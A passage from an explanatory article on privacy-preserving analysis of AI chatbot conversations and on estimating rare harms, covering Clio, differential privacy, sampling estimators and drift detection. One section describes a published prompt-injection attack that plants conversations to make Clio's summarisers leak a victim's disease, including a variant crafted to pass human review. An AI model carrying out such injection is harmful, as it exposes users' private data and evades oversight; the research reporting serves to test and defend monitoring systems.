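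When Anthropic's safety team uses Clio, it switches off the size thresholds and the final audit. Staff can trace the results back to individual accounts, which is how they found and removed groups of accounts working together. The main privacy protection for users in these runs is therefore that only a small number of authorised people can see the results.

Removing the threshold only partly solves the problem of rare harm. Ten scam conversations among a million would probably join a larger cluster of honest delivery messages, and the cluster's name would describe the honest majority. Tamkin and colleagues call Clio "not useful" for finding rare patterns such as a single case of extreme misuse, and say it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

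Analysts can spot small patterns more easily if they filter the conversations first. Before the 2024 US elections, Claude checked whether each conversation related to American politics or voting, and Clio clustered only those that did. Filtering helps only if analysts already know roughly what to look for.

A determined offender can also try to keep coordinated activity too small to form its own cluster. Anthropic does not publish the values of *k* it uses, because they could help someone work out that threshold.

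### Two tests of what the summaries leak

In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) tested whether private information leaks when clusters of conversations are described by quoting examples from them. He generated 3,000 synthetic conversations on 24 topics, planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in about 60% of them, and clustered the conversations with k-means. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings leaked, but at least one appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any.

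He then removed clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and deleted any text in the descriptions that matched the pattern of an email address, a phone number or one of the planted strings. No strings leaked after that. This offers only limited reassurance, because he knew the patterns when he wrote the filter and did not test the two defences separately. Such a filter would also miss a description like "the baker in a small Welsh village who is getting divorced", which could identify someone without matching any of the patterns.

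*CanaryBench* tells us little about Clio, because Clio's models write new descriptions instead of quoting. It does show that a size threshold can hide many subjects from an analyst while removing little of the traffic. The threshold cut the number of published clusters by two-fifths, from 54 to 32, but the removed clusters held only about 7% of the planted strings. Because the strings were scattered at random, those clusters probably held about 7% of the conversations too.

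Annamalai and colleagues tested Clio's design against an attack. They ran their own copy of the system, without the final audit, and wrote 100 fictional medical chats, each giving a person's age, gender, symptoms and disease. They mixed these with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn their disease from the published descriptions.

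The attacker submitted conversations designed to be placed in the victim's cluster. They contained hidden instructions, a technique called *prompt injection*, that steered the summarising models into including the victim's details.

In one version of the attack, the attacker named a disease only when a description revealed one, and otherwise declined to guess. The results depended heavily on which models ran the copy of Clio:

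| Models running the copy of Clio | Chats for which the attacker named a disease | Correct when named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 65%" is for Qwen, whereas Anthropic uses Claude. The paper also reports success rates of 34% to 39% against Claude, but these include cases where the attacker fell back on guessing from the age, gender and symptom. Guessing alone was right 22% of the time. The 17% figure is therefore a better measure of what the copy of Clio gave away.

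The attack became much less effective in larger runs because the attacker's conversations were less likely to end up in the victim's cluster. When the attacker knew five symptoms and Claude ran the system, the share of diseases revealed fell from 26% with 1,000 WildChat conversations to 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. Anthropic's published studies have generally used even larger samples. However, an attacker with many targets could expose many people even at a 2% rate, and the attacker was still right whenever he named a disease.

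The built-in auditor marked none of the 163 cluster descriptions from which Annamalai and colleagues had extracted a disease as a privacy violation. It gave more than half of them the best possible score. Its explanations were correct that age and gender are common details and that the descriptions contained no names, but an attacker who already knows a person's age, gender and symptoms may not need a name. The auditor sees only the description, so it cannot account for what a reader already knows.

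In another test, researchers tried to extract secret access codes from programming chats and succeeded in 56 of 100 cases. They had made this easier by writing chats in which the user asked the assistant to keep the code exactly as written.

When the researchers reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible the attack would be in practice, and described possible defences, including better filtering of sensitive details and tighter access to the system. After the 2026 pilot with outside institutions, it reported that independent testers had failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider someone who plants conversations in Claude and then reads the published clusters. An outside researcher, or an acquaintance who knew the study's design, might be able to do this.

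Sampling gives Anthropic some protection against this attack, which works only if the sample includes both the victim's conversation and enough of the attacker's. If a run samples one conversation in 100, the victim's has a 1% chance of being included, and the attacker must submit about 100 times as many conversations as the attack needs in the sample. In the pilot, Anthropic staff also reviewed every cluster before sharing the results. But Annamalai and colleagues developed a version of the attack that produces innocent-looking descriptions, which a reviewer might easily approve. The dispute is mainly about how many conversations an attacker could plant, and Annamalai and colleagues note that Anthropic itself has reported malicious use on a very large scale.

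### Differential privacy and its price

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions, so they can fail if somebody gets round those instructions. *Differential privacy* instead sets a mathematical limit, under which a published result should be almost as likely whether or not your conversation was in the data. Anyone who reads the result can then learn very little about whether your conversation was included or what you wrote.

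The usual method is to add random noise to the published counts. Suppose a cluster contains 40 conversations, including yours. If a company publishes the exact number, someone who knows about the other 39 can work out that yours is there. If the company first changes the number by a small random amount, it might publish 38 or 41, and it could easily have published either number without your conversation in the cluster.

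Formally, take any two sets of conversations *x* and *x′* that differ by one conversation, and any possible outcome *E*. A system *M* is differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*x*) gives *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) gives *E*] + δ

δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 1, leaving δ aside, one conversation can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise. With the kind of noise commonly used for counts, a number published at ε = 1 would be within two of the true count about 93% of the time. This noise hardly affects a cluster of 10,000 conversations, but it makes a cluster with a single conversation hard to tell from an empty cluster.

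Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, applied this to conversation summaries. Their system, developed at Google Research, works in five steps:

1. It prepares a list of about 200 keywords, using noise so that no single conversation has much influence on the list.
2. It clusters the embedded conversations with a noisy form of k-means.
3. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that appear too small.
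4. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a language model chooses up to five keywords from the list for each one. The system adds noise to the totals and keeps the most common keywords.
5. A language model writes a description of the cluster from those keywords alone.

The last model receives only differentially private results, not the conversations. Nothing computed from those results alone can weaken the privacy protection, so the guarantee holds whatever the model outputs.

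Liu and colleagues compared Urania's results with those from a simplified copy of Clio, using conversations from the public collection LMSYS-Chat-1M. They measured how many of the topics in the copy's descriptions also appeared in Urania's. Each step that uses the data has its own ε, and the totals below are the sums of these values, including 1 for the keyword list and 1 for the cluster sizes.

| Total ε | Most that one conversation can multiply a probability | Topics recovered |
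|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| 8 | 3,000 | 27% |
| 5 | 150 | 8% |

Even the strictest setting gives a fairly weak privacy guarantee in theory, yet it loses more than nine-tenths of the topics. The noisy clustering is a major cause of this loss. As ε fell, the number of clusters dropped from about 3,700 to 300, and some cluster centres were so far from the data that no conversations were assigned to them.

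The descriptions also became vaguer. For example, when one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the copy of Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model used as a judge still rated Urania's descriptions better in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This result doesn't mean much, because both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the judge scored them separately.

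The formal guarantee is stronger evidence of privacy than Liu and colleagues' own leak test. They tried to tell from the descriptions whether a small data set contained a sensitive conversation. They scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the copy of Clio, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With only 200 runs for each system, a gap that small could easily be chance.

Annamalai and colleagues ran a harder test, attacking a version of Urania running on Claude. When their attacker named a disease, he was right 48% of the time at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50, compared with 100% against their copy of Clio. They chose these very loose settings for comparison and do not recommend them. The noise helped partly by adding unrelated diseases to the descriptions, so an attacker could no longer trust them.

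Urania's guarantee limits what the results can reveal about any one conversation, but many people have hundreds. The limit for all of a person's conversations together rises in proportion to how many they have, so ε = 1 per conversation becomes ε = 20 for someone with 20. Liu and colleagues leave the protection of whole users to future work.

Better clustering methods might recover more of the common topics, but no method can use differential privacy and also report single cases reliably. Suppose a system with ε = 1 raises an alarm in 90% of runs when one particular dangerous conversation is in the data, and no alarm in the other 10%. Ignoring the tiny δ, differential privacy means that when the conversation is absent, the system can raise no alarm in at most 27% of runs (2.7 × 10%), so it must raise a false alarm in at least 73%. Safety staff who want to find that conversation need results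 without this protection, which makes limits on who can see those results very important.

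## How can the rate of a rare harm be estimated?

Rare harms are hard to count, even for staff who can read any conversation. The new scam in the invented service accounts for 1,000 of the month's 100 million conversations, or one in 100,000. If reviewers draw 100,000 conversations at random, they will find one scam on average, but often none.

Each draw misses the scam with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is 0.00001. The chance that all *n* draws miss it is

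(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

Here *np* is 1, so the chance that the sample contains no scams is e^(−1), or about 37%. The chance that it contains exactly one is also about 37%, and the chance that it contains two or more is about 26%. The reviewers' estimate could therefore easily be zero or twice the true rate.

The rate of a common problem is also hard to estimate if the sample is small enough. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) gives the example of a platform where 2% of visible posts break the rules. A random sample of ten posts would probably include none or one of these, giving an estimate of 0% or 10%.

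### What an empty sample can show

An empty sample does rule out high rates. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a sample would have only a 5% chance of coming back empty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The result is called the *rule of three*. If *n* random draws contain no cases, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. If a sample of 100,000 conversations contains no scams, the bound is 3 in 100,000, so the month's traffic could contain up to 3,000 scams. To show that the scam occurs in fewer than one conversation in a million, reviewers would have to read 3 million conversations and find no scams.

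The rule assumes independent draws. If reviewers pick 1,000 accounts at random and read 100 conversations from each, they read 100,000 conversations. But a scammer's conversations are mostly in a few accounts, so *n* may be closer to 1,000.

The 3/*n* bound also assumes that reviewers recognise every scam they read. If they recognise only a share *r*, the bound rises to 3/(*rn*), or 6/*n* if they miss half. Language models used as reviewers can miss far more. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that models checking the work of AI agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the patterns of defect. On one set of conversations, the checking model reported no defects. The paper argues that such a result can't limit the true rate without independent human labels. This follows from the formula, because an unmeasured *r* could be close to zero, which leaves 3/(*rn*) with no upper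 limit.

Social networks have the same difficulty with their rarest violations. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi and Nimar S., 2020) describes a system for harms that affect between one item in 10,000 and one in 100,000. On many days, reviewers find no violations, even though the network carefully chooses which items to send them. The system therefore reports a daily upper bound instead of a best estimate. This is less misleading than reporting zero, but the bound also depends on how many items the reviewers read. If a company halved that number, the bound after a sample with no violations would double even if nothing else had changed.

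Once a sample contains some cases, the precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many it contains. The typical chance error, as a fraction of the rate, is about 1/√(*np*), where *np* is the expected number of cases. To estimate a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, reviewers need to find about 96 cases. For the scam, that means reading 9.6 million random conversations.

Even with automated review, a random sample of traffic may be too small to measure a rare harm. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes tests on about 1.3 million conversations, and says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million.

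### Reading more where harm is likely

A monitor can scan all 100 million conversations, but the number it flags can be far higher than the number of scams. Suppose there are 1,000 scams, and the monitor catches 95% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless conversations. It flags 950 scams and about 100,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged conversations is a scam.

But the flags still make scams much easier to find. Nearly one flagged conversation in 100 is a scam, compared with one in 100,000 across the service.

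*Stratified sampling* uses this information without treating the monitor's flags as verdicts. The company samples the suspicious traffic more heavily, then weights each sampled conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection, so one with a one in ten chance counts as ten. The estimated number of harmful conversations is

estimated total = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

where the sum runs over the sampled conversations, yᵢ is 1 if conversation *i* is harmful and 0 if not, and πᵢ was its chance of selection. This is the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*. It is right on average because each harmful conversation adds 1/πᵢ with probability πᵢ, and so contributes exactly 1 in the long run. With simple random sampling inside each stratum *h*, the formula becomes

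estimated total = Σ Nₕ × kₕ / nₕ

where Nₕ is the number of conversations in the stratum, nₕ is the number that reviewers read, and kₕ is the number they find to be harmful. Dividing the total by the number of conversations in the whole traffic gives the rate.

Now suppose a slightly weaker monitor puts 900 of the 1,000 scams in a suspicious stratum of 100,000 conversations. The other 100 scams are among the remaining 99.9 million. The company reviews 10,000 conversations from each stratum.

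| | Suspicious stratum | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000 | 99,900,000 |
| Scams (unknown to the reviewers) | 900 | 100 |
| Conversations reviewed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Weight of each reviewed conversation | 10 | 9,990 |
| Scams the reviewers should expect to find | 90 | 0.01 |
| Typical estimate | 900 | 0 |
| Typical 95% range | about 720 to 1,080 | 0 to about 30,000 |

The company gets a fairly precise estimate of the scams in the suspicious stratum, which are the ones its monitor can detect. In the rest, the reviewers have a 99% chance of finding no scams. If they find none, the rate there could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three, which is about 30,000 scams. The company therefore can't tell whether the monitor missed a hundred scams or tens of thousands.

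In about one month in 100, the reviewers would find a scam in the large stratum. It would count as 9,990, and the company's estimate of the total would jump from about 900 to nearly 11,000. The estimator is still right on average, because 99 months of zero and one month of 9,990 average out to about 100, but the estimate for a single month can be far off.

Each harmful conversation adds roughly (1 − π)/π to the estimate's variance, a standard measure of its random error, where π is the conversation's chance of being sampled. A scam in the suspicious stratum adds 9, while a scam in the rest of the traffic adds 9,989. The rest of the traffic therefore produces about 99% of the variance, although it contains only a tenth of the scams. This makes the company's estimate least certain for scams that look ordinary to the monitor, including those that scammers have deliberately disguised.

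Moving more reviews to the large stratum helps only a little. If reviewers did all 20,000 reviews there and found no scams, the stratum could still contain up to 15,000. They would need a sample of about 300,000 with no scams to lower that limit to 1,000.

*Neyman allocation* is a standard formula for dividing reviews among strata to minimise the variance. It makes each stratum's share proportional to Nₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), where pₕ is the rate of harm in the stratum. In this example, it would assign about 18,300 of the 20,000 reviews to the large stratum. Reviewers would then find about 16 scams instead of 90, making the reviews much less useful to investigators looking for scammers. The company would also need to know the rates, or at least guess them, before using the formula.

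A stratum can be as small as a single item, with its own chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses this approach to measure rule-breaking posts each day. Each post's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from a machine-learning model. A small constant added to the score keeps every post's chance above zero. Pinterest then divides each sampled post's contribution to the estimate by its chance of selection, as in the Horvitz–Thompson formula. A wrong risk score therefore affects which posts Pinterest reviews, but the score is not used to label them.

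Across three policy areas, this method raised the share of sampled posts that broke the rules to 6 to 11 times the share Pinterest found when sampling on views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, it can usually detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in a weekly average.

Dobi and colleagues also simulated what happens when the risk score gets worse at separating bad posts from good ones. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but their confidence intervals widened by up to 63%. Relying too heavily on the score also widened the intervals. Raising the score to the fourth power made them nearly three times as wide, because an occasional bad post with a low score received an enormous weight.

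This is encouraging for a company with a mediocre monitor, but bad posts made up 0.5% of the simulated population, which is 500 times the scam's rate of one in 100,000. If bad posts were as rare as the scam, the sample might contain none with low scores, and the calculated confidence interval would then be far too narrow.

### Correcting a monitor's count

A company may want to use a monitor's labels directly, since reading millions of conversations is out of the question for people. If it knows the monitor's error rates, it can try to work backwards from the share of traffic flagged. Let *p* be the true rate, *r* the recall, *f* the false positive rate and *q* the flagged share. Then

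q = rp + f(1 − p)

Rearranging this gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which comes from medical screening:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

The correction formula works well for common behaviour. Suppose 5% of conversations ask for medical advice, and a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The monitor flags 5.45% of the traffic, from which the formula recovers the true 5%. If someone had mismeasured the false positive rate as 0.9%, the formula would give 5.1%, which is close enough for most purposes.

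The formula is much less reliable for the scam, which occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations. With a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor flags 0.10095% of conversations. Subtracting the 0.1% leaves only 0.00095%. If the company measures the false positive rate as 0.09%, again a tenth too low, the estimate is 11.5 scams per 100,000 conversations instead of 1. If the measurement is a tenth too high, the estimate is below zero. Even after checking 10 million harmless conversations, the company's measurement of the false positive rate would typically be off by about 1 in 100,000, which is as large as the rate of the scam.

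Pinterest's engineers focus on false positives for this reason. In one of their examples, a violation accounts for 0.1% of views and the labelling model's false positive rate is also 0.1%, so about half of the model's positive labels are wrong. Poor recall matters less, because a model that misses a tenth of the violations lowers the measured rate by only a tenth. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate internally and applies the formula when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. It also measures the error rates on posts sampled in the same way as the rest, because risky posts may be harder to label than ordinary ones.

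The formula also fails when the monitor is barely better than guessing. The denominator *r* − *f*, known as *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. Dividing by *J* multiplies any error in the numerator by 1/*J*, so a *J* of 0.1 makes the error ten times as large.

A company also cannot safely measure the error rates once and reuse them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on exam questions by having language models mark other models' answers. In biology, one marker had a *J* of 0.38 on answers from one model but 0.09 on answers from another. Using the same error rates for both models produced a confident conclusion that the better one was worse. A safety team could make the same mistake if it used its monitor's error rates on one model's conversations to compare that model with its successor.

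### Adding a few human labels to many machine labels

Another approach is to let people label a random sample of the conversations and use their answers to correct the machine's average. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the method of that name, often shortened to PPI. For a rate, the formula is

estimate = (average machine label on all the traffic) + (average of human label − machine label on the reviewed sample)

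Suppose a model labels 6% of a million conversations as requests for medical advice. People then read a random 2,000 of the million and find that the model wrongly labelled 40 as medical and missed 16. The average correction is (16 − 40)/2,000, or −1.2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 4.8%.

The human labels alone would also give an estimate of 4.8%, but the 95% interval would extend about 0.9 percentage points either side, compared with 0.7 for PPI. To get the same precision as PPI without the model, people would have to read about 3,300 conversations. PPI helps here because the model mislabels a smaller share of conversations than the share in which people ask for medical advice.

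PPI does not need separate estimates of recall and the false positive rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI also has a smaller variance than the older Rogan–Gladen estimator when the random sample of human labels is large. One practical advantage of the Rogan–Gladen estimator is that a company can measure recall on a separate collection of known harmful conversations, although it then has to assume that the monitor does equally well on live traffic.

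For the scam, though, PPI can give a worse estimate than the human labels alone. If people review 10,000 random conversations, they will probably see about ten false alarms and no scams. The number of false alarms varies by chance, which gives the PPI estimate a typical error of about 32 per 100,000, when the true rate is 1 per 100,000. That is ten times the typical chance error from the human labels alone.

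A later version, PPI++, avoids this by choosing how much the machine's labels should count:

estimate = (average human label) + λ × (average machine label on all the traffic − average machine label on the reviewed sample)

When λ is 1, the method is essentially ordinary PPI, and when λ is 0, it uses only the human labels. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the best λ. For the scam monitor it is about 0.01, so the machine's labels get almost no weight and reduce the typical error by less than 1%. The monitor was much more useful for choosing which conversations people should read.

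The correction also depends on how the company chose the conversations for people to label. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that the basic method needs the labelled and unlabelled cases to come from the same population. If people label only flagged conversations, they will correct the false alarms but never see the misses. A company can sample flagged conversations more heavily if it weights each correction by 1/π, where π is the conversation's probability of being chosen for labelling. But people still have to read unflagged conversations to find the monitor's misses, and in the two-stratum example, reading 10,000 of them could not rule out 30,000 scams.

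If customers decide which conversations a company's staff may see, and are less willing to share harmful ones, both PPI and an estimate from human labels alone will be biased, and weighting cannot correct this. Song and colleagues also warn against correcting a model with the same cases used to train it, because the model will look more accurate on those cases than it really is and the confidence interval will be too narrow.

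### Rates that AI developers have published

AI developers have begun to publish rates for behaviour that is rare, though much more common than the scam. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and a model rated how serious each case was. The most common severe problem was "reality distortion potential", where the conversation could give the user a badly mistaken view of reality. It occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

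With 1.5 million conversations, sampling error is small. A rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 1,500 cases, and chance would move the estimate by only about 5% in either direction. Errors in the model's ratings could matter much more. If the model wrongly gave a severe rating to one harmless conversation in 2,000, those mistakes would account for half of a measured rate of one in 1,000. The study measures the potential for harm rather than actual harm, because a transcript often does not show what the user went on to believe or do.

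Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but only in conversations on which users had given feedback. These conversations are not a random sample, and the researchers acknowledge that the increase may reflect a change in who gives feedback.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The two figures use different definitions, so dividing one by the other would not give the number of such messages an affected user sends.

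OpenAI used an automated system to detect these conversations and said it had to accept some false positives to get useful recall. It did not publish the sample size, a confidence interval or the system's error rates. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. If the system wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, about 400,000 of those 1.2 million would be false positives. The estimate is good evidence that the problem affects many people, but it is too imprecise to show whether a small month-to-month change is real.

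Human labels would not settle every case either. OpenAI asked clinicians whether the model's replies in sensitive conversations were acceptable, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Rates on social media

Social media companies have measured rare harms for longer. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10% to 0.11% two quarters earlier. Like Pinterest, Meta counts views, whereas OpenAI counts users and messages. If Facebook started showing a violent video to fewer people, its measured rate of violent content would fall even if the video stayed up. So although Meta's figures are similar in size to OpenAI's, this does not mean that the two services are equally safe.

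Comparing one company's rates over time is easier, but the company's methods can change too. Facebook's rate for violent and graphic content tripled in about a year and a half. The early figures below come from Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. The explanation for the third quarter of 2025 comes from Meta's report, as quoted in The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*.

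| Period | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the rise |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06% to 0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | 0.09% | People shared more of it, and Meta was trying to remove fewer posts by mistake |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Higher again | Largely changes in reviewers' training and procedures, which affected how they labelled samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15% to 0.16% | |
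| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20% to 0.21% | Real-world events |

Some of the increase is therefore probably a change in labelling, and these figures do not show how much.

An overall rate can also stay flat while one group receives far more abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers before and after Meta relaxed its moderation. Threats of violence rose from 1,800 to 7,600 and targeted hate from 6,900 to more than 30,000, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025, as The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports.

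Both claims could be true. Even a fourfold increase in abuse of a few hundred politicians would barely change a figure expressed as a percentage of all Facebook views. Meta had also rewritten its hate-speech rules to allow some posts aimed at immigrants and LGBTQ people, so its measure may leave out some posts that the campaign group counts. A company that cares about a small group of users needs to sample that group as its own stratum.

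Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company will use AI tools to help measure prevalence in its next reports, another change to its measurements. Unless Meta labels at least one period's sample with both the old and new methods, outsiders will struggle to tell a change in harm from a change in labelling. Pinterest partly avoids this problem by periodically relabelling older samples when its policies or prompts change.

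## How can a monitor tell that its users or their requests have changed?

Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of consumer ChatGPT messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% to 73%, while daily messages grew nearly sixfold, according to the sample that Chatterji and colleagues drew at OpenAI. Work messages more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but their share fell because other messages grew eightfold.

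The topics of ChatGPT messages changed too. Between July 2024 and July 2025, writing fell from 36% of messages to 24%, and requests for information rose from 14% to 24%. Technical help fell from 12% to about 5%, perhaps because programmers had moved to the API and to coding agents. Requests involving images and other media jumped in April 2025, when ChatGPT gained a new image generator.

### Changed habits or new users

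The non-work share could have risen because existing users changed their habits or because newcomers used ChatGPT differently. To separate these explanations, Chatterji and colleagues grouped users into *cohorts* by the quarter in which they first used ChatGPT, then tracked each cohort's non-work share. Newer cohorts had a higher share, but the share also rose within older cohorts. Among people who had joined by mid-2024, it stayed close to the share for all users. The researchers conclude that changed habits explain most of the rise.

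They published the cohort figures only as a chart, so the split below uses invented numbers that add up to the real totals. Suppose that in June 2025, people who had joined by June 2024 sent 40% of messages, of which 70% were unrelated to work. Newcomers sent the other 60%, of which 75% were unrelated to work. The overall share is then 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 75 = 73%, and the rise divides as follows:

rise = change among earlier users + newcomers' share of messages × (newcomers' rate − earlier users' rate)

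20 = (70 − 53) + 0.6 × (75 − 70) = 17 + 3

Changed habits account for 17 of the 20 points. But the overall share would also have been 73% if the earlier users had stayed at 53% and the newcomers had been at about 86%, and then the newcomers would have caused the whole rise. You can't tell from the total alone which of these happened.

A safety team can do the same calculation with harmful conversations. If newcomers account for a rise, the team might look at where they are signing up from. If long-standing users account for it, a new product feature or a trick spreading online is a more likely cause. A change within a cohort doesn't prove that individuals changed. If some people moved their work to a business plan, which the ChatGPT study excludes, their cohort's non-work share would rise even though they used ChatGPT for work as much as before.

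### Comparing two periods

The economists knew which change they wanted to measure, but a monitor also needs to notice changes that nobody has defined. The usual method has three steps:

1. Choose a *reference window*, a past period to compare with the present. It should cover the same days of the week, and ideally a similar time of year, because school holidays alone will change the traffic.
2. Turn each request into numbers. These can be an embedding or the outputs of a classifier the company already runs, such as its scores for fraud and self-harm.
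3. Draw a sample from each period and apply a *two-sample test*, which calculates how often a difference this large would arise by chance if the traffic had not changed.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared embeddings of real prompts from the public WildChat collection using MAUVE, a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. Randomly drawn pairs of samples averaged 0.96, while samples from different times between April 2023 and May 2024 averaged 0.54. The score tended to fall as the gap in time grew. Later prompts were often longer, with more detailed instructions about format.

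Different groups of users also sent different prompts. Scores averaged 0.61 for groups defined by when people joined and how much they used the service, and about 0.05 for groups defined by place. The score for places may partly reflect language and so exaggerate the difference in what people wanted. The researchers meant to include only English prompts, but one of their examples from Paris is in French.

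*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) describes a test that gives the probability that a difference is due to chance, which a similarity score alone doesn't provide. Its original purpose was to detect machine-written text and false statements by language models, but the calculation works on any two sets of embeddings. The test pools the two samples, finds each reference item's nearest neighbour in the pool, and counts how many of those neighbours come from the reference sample. If the traffic has changed, reference items will tend to have each other as neighbours.

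Suppose an embedding is a single number, and a company has four requests from each week:

- Reference week: 2, 4, 7, 11
- This week: 40, 42, 45, 49

The nearest neighbour of 2 is 4, that of 4 is 2, that of 7 is 4, and that of 11 is 7. All four neighbours come from the reference week, so the count is 4, the highest possible.

To see how often chance would produce this count, the company can reassign the week labels in every possible way. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight requests as the reference week, and three of them give a count of 4: the real labelling, its reverse, and the one that puts 2, 4, 40 and 42 together. If the week made no difference, a count this high would occur 3 times in 70, or about 4% of the time. Many analysts treat a result below 5% as evidence of a change.

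With 1,000 requests from each week, there are too many possible labellings to try them all, but Zakharov and colleagues give exact formulas for the count's mean and variance. If nothing has changed, about 500 of the 1,000 reference requests should have a neighbour from their own week. The calculation assumes that requests are interchangeable, so a single account that sends 200 nearly identical requests could trigger an alarm. Sampling one request per account avoids this.

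The company can also train a classifier to tell old requests from new ones, then test it on requests it has not seen. If the classifier does clearly better than guessing, the traffic has changed, and staff can read the requests it most confidently labels as new for clues about what changed. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) found this method useful for describing a change, but it needed more data than other methods to detect one. They got the best overall results by comparing an existing classifier's outputs on old and new data, which is convenient for a company that already runs a monitor.

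Their experiments used small images rather than text. When a change affected only 10% of the images, one of their best methods detected it 54% of the time with 1,000 new images and 66% with 10,000. The tests can also detect changes that don't matter. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, Rabanser and colleagues found a clear difference between the training and test images, partly because the sixes were drawn at a slightly different angle. This difference did not reduce the classifier's accuracy.

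### Testing every day

A company that tests daily will get false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

The company could divide the 5% by 30 and use a threshold of about 0.17% a day, but that covers only a month. For a test with no end date, it could use a threshold of 5%/(*t*(*t* + 1)) on day *t*. This gives 2.5% on the first day and 0.83% on the second, and the daily thresholds never add up to more than 5%. By day 30 the threshold is about 0.005%, so only a very large change would raise an alarm.

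*Sequential tests* are less wasteful because they accumulate evidence from day to day. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes tests that control the chance of a false alarm no matter how often a company checks the results. They track the model's errors, or another measure of harm chosen in advance, so a harmless change in topics need not trigger an alarm.

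Measuring errors normally requires fresh labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proposes a method that doesn't need them, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines human and machine labels. A method without labels must rely on another signal of error, and a user who disguises harmful requests may be able to fool that signal too.

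### Estimating a new rate of harm from the monitor's output

A company may be able to estimate a change in the share of harmful conversations without labelling new ones. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia detector trained on X-rays when 0.1% of patients had the disease. The following January, it flags 5% of patients. The detector is the same, so the patients must have changed, but 5% may not be the true rate of pneumonia.

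Their method uses one equation for each category *i*:

share labelled *i* = Σⱼ P(labelled *i* | truly *j*) × true share of *j*

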